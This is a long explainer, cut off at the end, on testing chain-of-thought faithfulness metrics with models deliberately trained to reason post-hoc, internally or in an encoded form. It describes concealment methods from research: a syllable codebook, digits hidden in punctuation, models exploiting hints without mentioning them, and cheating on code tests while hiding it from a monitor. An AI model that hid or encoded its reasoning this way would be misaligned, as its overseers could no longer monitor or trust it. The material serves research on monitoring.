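# Models trained to reason unfaithfully: post-hoc, internalised and encoded chains of thought as tests for faithfulness metrics

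## Why faithfulness metrics need models with known flaws

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Given a puzzle, a model may write a few hundred words restating the rules, trying a case and counting before it gives a number. Users of earlier models had to ask for this in the prompt, typically with the words "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, do it by default. Their developers train them to reason at length and reward them for correct final answers, mostly without grading the reasoning.

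The extra text makes models better at hard problems and gives overseers something to read. Developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions. Models that exploit a loophole in a test often write beforehand that they will do so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack", according to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

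Korbak and colleagues also give an architectural reason why this should work. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. To run a result through the layers again, the model has to write a token and then read it. A task that needs enough steps in sequence therefore forces the model to use its chain of thought as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may reason out loud without needing to, and it might have given the same answer without the text. Even on hard tasks, the way a human reads the text is not guaranteed to match the way the network uses it.

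### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier formulation, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning can be correct without being faithful, as when a model writes a flawless derivation that had nothing to do with its answer. A bad argument is still faithful if it led the model to a wrong answer. Faithfulness also differs from legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text.

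Reasoning models' chains of thought are not always faithful. In an experiment that Anthropic described in 2025, researchers added hints about the answer to test questions, confirmed that the hints had influenced the models, and then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The hint experiment works because the researchers planted one cause of the answer themselves, so they knew what a faithful chain of thought had to include. Without the hint, they would be reading a plausible paragraph and would not know what else had happened in the network.

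### A score with nothing to check it against

Most attempts to measure faithfulness more generally alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% with or without the reasoning.

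Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to see the model's real reasoning process, so they could not say whether their list of possible failures was complete, or how much weight to give each test relative to the others. Their results are therefore not enough to conclude that the model reasoned faithfully about algebra and unfaithfully about science.

A low score on a faithfulness metric may mean that the model's reasoning is unfaithful, or that the metric is measuring something else. A high score is no easier to interpret. For example, a model trained on only one format of reasoning may change its answer when an experimenter deletes or replaces the reasoning text, simply because the input now looks unfamiliar. That would raise some scores and make the reasoning look more important than it is. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is correct.

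Researchers met this problem before chains of thought were common, when explanations ranked input words by how much they had mattered to a prediction. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) observes that metrics may disagree about the same explanation. It proposes grading metrics by diagnosticity, the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) names the lack of access to a prediction's true rationale as a main challenge in comparing metrics.

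The bad-metric explanation is plausible. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edited facts inside models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then ran seven well-known metrics on them, including the four tests from Lanham and colleagues. Each metric often failed to beat a random baseline.

The need for a working metric has grown. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) write in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI has so far relied on chain-of-thought monitoring, and they expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, already reports a decline in monitorability relative to earlier models. A developer who wants to catch such a decline during training needs a metric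 that detects it and some reason to trust that metric.

### Three failures and one small puzzle

Lanham and colleagues (2023) had three particular failures in mind. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) study much the same three in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, and call them pathologies. The three can be distinguished by asking whether the answer depends on the text being there at all, and whether it depends on what the text ordinarily means. A chain of thought is load-bearing if removing it makes the answer less likely.

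In one of the puzzles from Liu and colleagues, for example, the task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. Any two characters can be swapped, adjacent or not, and the answer is −1 if no rearrangement works. Suppose the string is 1101001.

A *healthy* chain of thought counts four 1s and three 0s, so the alternating version must start and end with 1, giving 1010101. The original string differs from this at positions 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each swap fixes two positions, so the answer is 2. Deleting this text leaves the model more or less guessing, while rewording it has little effect because the count is the same in any phrasing.

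*Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes to support an answer it has already settled on. Here the model has the answer 2 before it writes anything, for example because the prompt gave it away. It may then write the paragraph above word for word, and no reader could tell the two cases apart. The difference shows only if someone deletes the text, because the answer stays at 2. Lanham and colleagues caution that text written after the decision can still happen to describe it correctly, though there is no strong reason to expect that it will.

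*Internalised reasoning* is computation inside the network of which the written text carries nothing. The result can look absurd. Asked about 1101001, the model writes several lines about which date falls ten business days after some Monday in March, and then answers 2, which is right. Nothing in the text bears on the string, yet the text may still be load-bearing. Each token the model writes gives the network another pass, and it can use those passes to work on the string without putting any of the work into words. Remove the text and the passes go with it. Replace the dates with other irrelevant text of equal length and the answer should survive. (A network that could solve the puzzle without the extra passes would not need the text at all, and from the outside it would be hard to tell from the post-hoc case.)

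*Encoded reasoning* is reasoning that the answer depends on, written in a scheme that differs from the ordinary meaning of the words. For this puzzle, Liu and colleagues use a codebook that turns 0 into "ko", 1 into "pa", 2 into "ri", 3 into "mu", 4 into "te" and 5 into "lo", and replaces "swap" with "flip". The healthy working becomes something like "series pa pa ko pa ko ko pa, target pa ko pa ko pa ko pa, mismatches at ri, mu, te and lo, so ri flips". All the steps are there and the model needs them, but a paraphraser that removed the odd syllables would also remove the information. Other codes would be much harder to spot. A model could hide digits in punctuation or spacing, or use innocuous function words to stand for arithmetic operations.

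| Chain of thought | Does the answer depend on the text being there? | Does it depend on the text's ordinary meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | Yes |
| Post-hoc | No | No |
| Internalised | Yes | No, unrelated text of equal length would do |
| Encoded | Yes | No, it depends on a code that rewording breaks |

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish the last two rows, so Liu and colleagues use three metrics: one removes the text, one rewords it, and one replaces it with irrelevant text.

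### Building the flaw in

If nobody can look up the true process in an ordinary model, researchers can deliberately build a flaw into a model and test whether the metric detects it. Liu and colleagues call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where researchers study species such as the fruit fly *Drosophila* and the worm *C. elegans* to understand particular phenomena. The closer parallel may be a mouse bred to develop a disease so that a laboratory can test whether a blood test detects the disease.

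A low score is less ambiguous when the model has a known flaw. If a metric for encoded reasoning gives the same score to a model that writes "pa ko pa" and to a healthy one, the metric is probably at fault. Researchers can also use models with known flaws to test repairs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) took a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while concealing it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before corrective training and 37.4% after it. Those percentages are meaningful only because held-out tests independently showed which solutions were cheats.

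Training a model on flawed-looking text ensures that its own text will look flawed, but the underlying computation may not have changed to match. Whether it has may differ between the three organisms. A model that writes an encoded chain of thought might also solve part of the puzzle internally. Scope is another concern. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that compares faithfulness metrics, objects that existing notions of "ground-truth" faithfulness remain tied to particular tasks and constructions.

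### The set-up of the central study

Liu and colleagues make all their organisms by fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on examples so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on for each chosen weight matrix. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, called the rank, is 8 here.

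The starting model is OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents the model's family as fully open, with training data, intermediate stages and finished weights all available. Liu and colleagues chose three puzzles from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators that produce practically unlimited problems and check the answers automatically. Binary Alternation is the swapping puzzle. In Calendar Arithmetic, the model has to find the number of business days between two dates, or the date at some offset from another. In Largest Island, it has to find the area of the largest connected patch of 1s in a grid of 0s and 1s.

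For each task, the model trains for one pass (one epoch) over 5,000 triples of question, reasoning and answer. The training covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model learns to write the flawed text itself. The models differ in the content of their triples. For the post-hoc model the question reveals the answer, for the internalised model the reasoning belongs to a different puzzle, and for the encoded model the reasoning is encoded with the codebook.

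A fourth model is the control. It gets the same training, but on unaltered reasoning that a larger model had verified to lead to the right answer. Without it, a change in score could come from either the flaw or the fine-tuning on 5,000 puzzles. Liu and colleagues also measure every model at four checkpoints during training and compare these with the model before any fine-tuning. They assume this original model is a healthy baseline, but acknowledge that there is "no oracle" to confirm that a model's reasoning is healthy, and that some base models may already have the flaws in question.

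The metrics track the probability of the answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, given everything before it. Tracking this probability is more sensitive than checking whether the answer changed. If deleting the reasoning lowers the probability of "2" from 0.99 to 0.60, the model will still usually answer 2, but the reasoning clearly had an effect.

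For any of this to work, the tasks must be ones where a healthy model really needs its chain of thought. On something like ARC Easy, where the model scored 96% either way, a healthy text and a post-hoc one would be nearly impossible to tell apart by removing them. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for tasks with accuracy below 20% without reasoning and above 90% with it:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
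|---|---|---|
| Binary Alternation | 18% | 100% |
| Calendar Arithmetic | 15% | 93% |
| Largest Island | 18% | 92.5% |

The gaps are large, but Liu and colleagues selected the tasks using a different, smaller model, Qwen3-4B. OLMo-3-7B-Think probably needs its reasoning on these puzzles too, but the selection does not establish that. If the larger model can do some of them in a single step, its healthy reasoning will appear to affect its answers less than the table suggests. Choosing puzzles that a model can hardly solve without writing also makes it harder to train a model to solve them without writing anything relevant. Liu and colleagues report that they found it relatively hard to keep accuracy high in the internalised and encoded organisms.

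## Training a model to justify an answer it already has

The simplest way to get a model to justify a settled answer is to tell it the answer first. Some researchers state the answer in the prompt, while others train the model to pick it up from a hint. Researchers can also leave the model's weights unchanged, find its answer in the network's internal activity before it writes anything, and change the answer there. These methods differ in how well they support the researchers' claim that the resulting text is post-hoc.

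### The answer in the prompt

Liu and colleagues use the same questions, worked solutions and answers as for the healthy control, and change only the prompt. For example, in the swapping puzzle with the string 10001111001110, they add after the usual question that the correct answer is −1, and ask the model to "produce plausible reasoning for this answer" before giving it. They train the model to respond with the original worked solution, followed by the answer −1.

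The string has eight 1s and six 0s. An alternating string of 14 characters needs seven of each, so no number of swaps will make this one alternate, and −1 is the right answer. The post-hoc model does not learn from specially written rationalisations.

A model given the answer in its prompt may still use its reasoning to reach that answer. Here the model has −1 in the prompt, but it can also count the digits and get −1 from its own working. It therefore doesn't follow from the answer coming first that the reasoning "cannot contribute causally to answer derivation" and is post-hoc by design, as Liu and colleagues hold.

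Training doesn't determine whether the model copies its final answer from the prompt or reads it off the working. The prompt and the working agree in every example, so both methods predict the answer equally well. Part of the training even favours doing the work, because the solution contains intermediate results such as the number of 1s. The model has to count to predict these well, since many strings have the answer −1 and the answer alone doesn't reveal them.

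The weaker claim that the reasoning is unnecessary does hold. Liu and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that was "entirely unnecessary" for reaching the answer, and with −1 in the prompt the text is unnecessary whether or not the model relies on it. That may be enough to test a metric that works by deleting the text. But the text is unnecessary because of the prompt, not the training. When Liu and colleagues delete the reasoning to compute necessity for this organism, they leave the correct answer in the prompt. The original OLMo-3-7B-Think could presumably copy it too, so it is unclear what the fine-tuning adds.

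*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gets its post-hoc texts without fine-tuning, by giving ordinary models the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that lead to it. A model that complies is following instructions, which is quite different from settling on an answer without disclosing it and then writing reasoning as if the answer were still open.

One could test whether the model takes its answer from the prompt or from the working by making the two disagree. For example, one could put −1 in the prompt, paste in working that ends in 3, and see which answer the model gives. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

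### Rewarding answers to hinted questions

Fine-tuning on examples trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of the model's responses to the same question.

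Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, five right and three wrong, and each gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average reward is 0.625, so each right response is 0.375 above average and each wrong one is 0.625 below. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards in the group.) Training raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers it for the wrong ones. If the reward depends only on the answer, a careful derivation and an invented one that reach the same answer get the same credit.

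In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to build a post-hoc organism from Google's Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model. They put answer hints into multiple-choice prompts. The trained model gets 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, writes plausible reasoning each time, and never mentions the hint.

Singhal and Kumar describe a model finetuned "to silently exploit answer hints". Their description fits two different rewards. A reward for correct answers alone would make the silence a by-product, while a reward that also penalised mentioning the hint would train the silence directly.

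A reward for the answer alone can be enough to encourage the shortcut. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a Gemma 3 model of the same size on multiplication and division problems with an added line giving a Stanford professor's guess. The guess is right 75% of the time and the model earns +1 for a numerically correct answer, so always following the professor earns 0.75 on average. That beats calculating only if the model calculates correctly less than 75% of the time. Jia and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the text contains little about the shortcut. They also set up a code-repair task in which a model can pass the visible tests with a hardcoded table of expected outputs while describing a genuine search for the bug.

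The gap between 98% and 38% accuracy is good evidence that Singhal and Kumar's model uses the hints, but it is less informative about any single answer. The model might have solved up to 38 of every 100 questions without the hints, so they were decisive for at least 60 of the 98 correct answers, though the totals don't identify which ones.

### Looking for the change inside the network

Singhal and Kumar used transcoders to find out what GRPO had changed. Each layer of a transformer includes a block that turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the block's output, but only a few of its many internal units, or features, can be active at once, which makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also help reproduce the outputs of later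 layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* provides such tools for the Gemma 3 family and lists chain-of-thought faithfulness among their intended uses.

These transcoders had learned to reproduce the original Gemma. Singhal and Kumar ran them on the fine-tuned model without retraining and looked for failures in the reproduction, which they expected to mark computation that GRPO had added. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, in layers 12 and 15, were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model but never in the original.

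So the transcoders showed that the model had changed and roughly where, but they were much worse at showing what the change was for. The hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth of the total change from GRPO, and Singhal and Kumar acknowledge that the method can't distinguish reading a hint from a harmless change of format. Reinforcement learning often rewards format changes deliberately. In *Do models say what they learn?*, one of three reward functions for a loan-assessment model gave up to 0.5 for formatting, including putting the reasoning inside the right tags.

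The same weakness affects their most striking result, a correlation of r = 0.971 between reconstruction failures with correct hints and those with wrong hints. They take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of content. But a format change would also be the same under correct and wrong hints, so if format changes make up most of the signal, they could produce a correlation like this on their own.

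### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Models may also settle on an answer before writing their reasoning, even if no one trained them to. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. They used four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking whether a statement fits a set of premises, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and judging whether an action is socially acceptable.

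Their prompts end with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, before the model had written a word, they recorded its activations for 500 training questions per task. They averaged the activations over the questions it went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. For a new question, the more closely the activations at the colon point along w, the more likely the answer is to be "yes". A simple predictor of this kind is called a probe. Cox and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5.

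In every model the probe scored about 0.99 or higher on anachronisms and social judgments. It scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues then took correct responses and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with reasoning that implied the opposite answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
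|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% / 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical Deduction | 65.4% / 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social Chemistry | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports Understanding | 77.8% / 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

The probe is weakest where reasoning helps most, which makes sense if the model works out those answers while writing. In the other rows, answers that the probe can predict may still change. On anachronisms, the probe is almost perfect and deleting the reasoning has little effect, yet wrong reasoning changes 70% of the answers. On sport, the answer is mostly predictable in advance, but deleting the reasoning still changes it half the time. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that later text can overturn it.

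### Changing the answer from inside

Cox and colleagues tested whether w influences the answer by steering, which means adding multiples of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. They steered the model toward the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly, and report that its answers flipped in over half of cases.

A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, and a disrupted model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be wrong half the time. A control experiment therefore used random directions of the same length as w and at right angles to it. These also flipped answers, at a rate that levelled off at around 50%, but w was more effective at flipping answers in every model and task. The difference was clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which were the least affected by random directions.

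The steered models often wrote reasoning to go with their new answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had originally said that "telling on people" is not appropriate. When steered toward "yes", it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, which protects others, and said it was appropriate. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation: the premises are false but the conclusion follows from them. In other cases the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. It repeated that limes were the cheapest but answered that the statement was implausible.

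Many of the steered texts were incoherent, though. In a random sample of 200, GPT-5-mini labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that doesn't follow, and 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow. These labels are a little noisy, since a second run agreed with the first on 81.5% of the sample. One of the incoherent texts relied on the word "choyevness". Incoherent texts became more common as the steering grew stronger.

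In the limes case, the answer seems to have bypassed the text, since the text stayed correct while the answer changed. However, Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have partly pushed the model toward a word at the end. Stopping the steering before the answer would settle this, but they leave that to future work. Confabulation is harder to explain this way because the false premises come earlier. But steering toward "appropriate" might have changed how the network represents telling on people in general, in which case the text would be a fair account of a distorted computation.

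The method also worked poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. If so, steering would be a poor way to turn OLMo-3-7B-Think into a post-hoc organism.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, reports a similar effect on multiple-choice questions in three model families. Before any reasoning, the models' activations at each option's last few tokens and the delimiter after it represent whether that option is correct. Steering along this "correctness direction" makes a model confabulate reasoning for any chosen option. The study finds less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, in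 line with the weaker probes on logical deduction. This may also explain why Liu and colleagues had to supply the answer themselves, since a model can rarely solve the puzzles they chose without writing out its reasoning and so would seldom have an early answer to justify.

The name "correctness direction" may be misleading. *ChainSearch* (2026) looked for such directions in a model's reasoning on an arithmetic search task. Correct and incorrect reasoning were easy to tell apart in the activations, but a direction that captured one aspect of correctness did not necessarily capture another, and steering did not consistently improve accuracy.

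### When the text leaves out the hint

Tests with biased prompts go back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They usually count a text as unfaithful if a hint changes the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this rule confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, and it may leave out the hint while describing other parts of the process accurately. METR similarly argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that consistent faithfulness in all scenarios is "a very high bar" and may be more than most safety analyses need.

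Zaman and Srivastava gave models three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in XML metadata, and black squares marking an option. By the usual rule, at least 80% of the texts from their three smaller models were unfaithful. They then replaced each of these texts with an ellipsis. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this changed the answer in 531 of 1,181 cases on ARC-Easy, but in none of 83 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. In those 531 cases, the answer depended on a text that never mentioned the professor.

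One of their examples shows how this can happen. Asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury, a model first answered no, writing that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back. When told that a professor favoured yes, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and the flow would carry the coin along. The new reasoning supports the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, and the model may well have reached "yes" by following it.

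To separate the two routes, Zaman and Srivastava compared a text written with the hint to one written without it. When they added the hint to the prompt but kept the text written without it, any rise in the probability of the hinted answer was a direct effect. When they left the hint out but used the text written with it, any rise was an indirect effect through the text. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three smaller models on every dataset, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. The direct effect usually dominated with metadata hints, and the indirect effect with black squares. In Qwen3-32B, the texts written with metadata hints made the hinted answer less likely.

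Their other argument is weaker. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16, which they take as a sign that many omissions are just compression. In their single-response test, the same model mentioned the professor in 17–20% of the answers that the hint changed. At a rate of 17%, sixteen independent responses would include at least one mention 95% of the time. A model that left out the hint five times in six for any reason, including concealment, could therefore produce much the same result.

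They reply that the figure barely rises with metadata hints and black squares, whereas it should rise with every type of hint if mentions were random. A very low starting rate would also explain the small rise. Gemma 3 4B mentioned the metadata in 10 of 2,282 cases on ARC-Easy, and at that rate sixteen samples would include at least one mention only 7% of the time. The swapped texts are much better evidence for their view, and that evidence doesn't depend on how often a model mentions a hint.

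Zaman and Srivastava also relied on an automatic judge that was poor at detecting mentions. Its labels matched human labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated the deletion tests on texts without any of the hint's words and found the same overall pattern.

The Gemma model that Singhal and Kumar trained can therefore be labelled as using the hint without saying so, but its reasoning can't yet be labelled post-hoc. GRPO may have taught the model to write an argument for the hinted option and then follow it. In that case the answer would depend on the reasoning, and a metric that reported this would be right. Someone who treated the failure to mention the hint as ground truth for post-hoc reasoning would wrongly count that result as an error.

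### What each label guarantees

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* uses a stricter hint label. It keeps a case only if the model was wrong without the hint and right with it, and the text doesn't refer to the hint. This links the hint to individual answers, which overall accuracy can't do. But it doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer through the text, and a few answers might have changed without any hint because the model samples its responses.

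| Method | What the researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt (Liu and colleagues) | The answer was available in advance, so the text wasn't needed | Whether the model copied the answer or worked it out again |
| GRPO on hinted questions (Singhal and Kumar) | The hint decided most of the correct answers, and the text never mentions it | Which answers it decided, and whether it worked through the text |
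| Probe before the reasoning (Cox and colleagues) | The activations predict the answer | Whether the text could still change it |
| Steering (Cox and colleagues) | Their intervention changed the answer | Whether it acted through the text, around it, or on the answer's own tokens |

Putting the answer in the prompt is the safest way to test a metric that deletes the reasoning, because the model already has the answer and doesn't need the reasoning to reach it. It is also the setup least like a model that reaches its own answer early. Hints come closer, and the results on metadata suggest choosing hints that state the answer directly. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, Llama 3.3 70B followed such hints without mentioning them in 471 cases. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in only one of those cases.

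A stricter version of the answer-in-prompt model could learn from examples in which the prompt and the working disagree. If the prompt gives −1, the working ends in 3 and the target answer is −1, the model can't get the answer right by following its working. The drawback is that its final answer would contradict its working, which a reader could spot without a metric.

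## Training a model to compute without writing its reasoning

A post-hoc model has its answer before it starts writing, but a model with internalised reasoning works out its answer while writing about something else. Internalised reasoning is harder to train deliberately, because training examples can specify the text and the answer but not the model's computation.

### What extra tokens can do

At each layer of a transformer, attention combines a token's activations from the layer below with those of earlier tokens. A row of 50 dots between the question and the answer therefore gives the network 50 more places to compute. It can add one pair of numbers at the first dot and another pair at the second, then collect the results when it reaches the answer.

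The dots don't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence, though. In a model with 32 layers, later tokens can use a result from layer 20 of one dot only from layer 21 upwards, and they can't use a result from layer 32 at all. If the model wrote "7", the next pass could start from 7, but a dot is the same whatever the result was, so it gives the next pass no information about the result.

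Extra positions are enough for a model to compute a running sum modulo m. The task is to add up a list of numbers, keeping only the remainder after dividing by m at each step, so 4, 7, 2 and 9 modulo 10 give 4, 1, 3 and 2. The model doesn't have to compute the sums one after another, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. In principle, a single attention layer can average the numbers up to each position, for all positions at once. Multiplying each average by the number of terms in it gives the totals, and a fixed number of further steps gives the remainders.

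Now suppose the list contains instructions for shuffling five cups. The outcome depends on the order of the shuffles, so the model can't just take a total. It could still combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on, which would reduce 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. But a longer list needs more rounds, and a model has a fixed number of layers in which to do them. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle avoids this limit and can handle any list that fits in its context.

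Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, describe the limit on what dots can add in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. TC⁰ includes running sums modulo m but not the composition of long sequences of permutations (shuffles of a fixed set of items), under the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. In NC¹, circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work had shown that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate a transformer that answers immediately. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes this circuit wider, but its size stays polynomial and its depth stays fixed. So the dots can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, whereas a long enough written chain of thought can.

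These limits are for inputs of unbounded length and are a poor guide to any one puzzle. A model with dozens of layers might manage the ten rounds needed for 1,000 shuffles. A model also doesn't necessarily learn what is possible in principle. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers parity, a sum modulo 2. In idealised transformers whose attention picks out a single position instead of averaging, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial, while a written chain of thought only has to grow in proportion to the input. The proof doesn't cover ordinary attention, which can average, but in an experiment with a trained transformer, dots also failed to extend the lengths at which it learned parity.

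### How much fits between two written tokens

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and mark the points that count as interpretable, such as the prompt and the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would make any function shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so they take one circuit and report its depth as an upper bound.

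Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its depth is 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairwise addition, and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

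The total is 9. Width adds little, since even 1,000 numbers take only ten rounds to add.

The same calculation applies to Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. In 22 of these layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each layer has a depth of 169. The other four cover the full context of 32,768 tokens and have a depth of 181 each. Reading in the token and producing the output add 48, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

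Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, get 1,954 for the same model. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and their version allows each operation to be any function of two 32-bit values. A multiplication, an addition and a ReLU can then count as one step, and two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit into one value. The network hasn't changed, so these figures are useful only for comparing models under the same rules. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of d numbers and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

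depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the context would add only 26, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in open models with a written chain of thought. They acknowledge that their measure has flaws. For example, most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a repeated normalisation that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. But the differences they care about are much larger. A model that reasons by feeding its internal state, instead of a token, back into its first layer multiplies its depth by the number of such steps. A thousand steps would raise Gemma 3 1B's depth from about 2,000 to about 2 million.

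OpenAI's Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors, but it doesn't seem to have been trained to compute without writing its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as that of the models just before Astra, but they say the cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear.

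Depth limits what a model can compute between tokens, but it doesn't show what the model does compute there. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change depth, so a model organism trained to internalise its reasoning has the same depth as the model it was trained from. Sheffield and colleagues also count written tokens as interpretable even when training has made them illegible, because they want a figure developers can calculate before training. The limit still holds for a model that writes only dots, because the dots carry no intermediate results and the whole computation has to fit within the depth of one forward pass. It wouldn't hold for a model that writes its reasoning in a code, because the encoded tokens can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next.

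### Rows of dots

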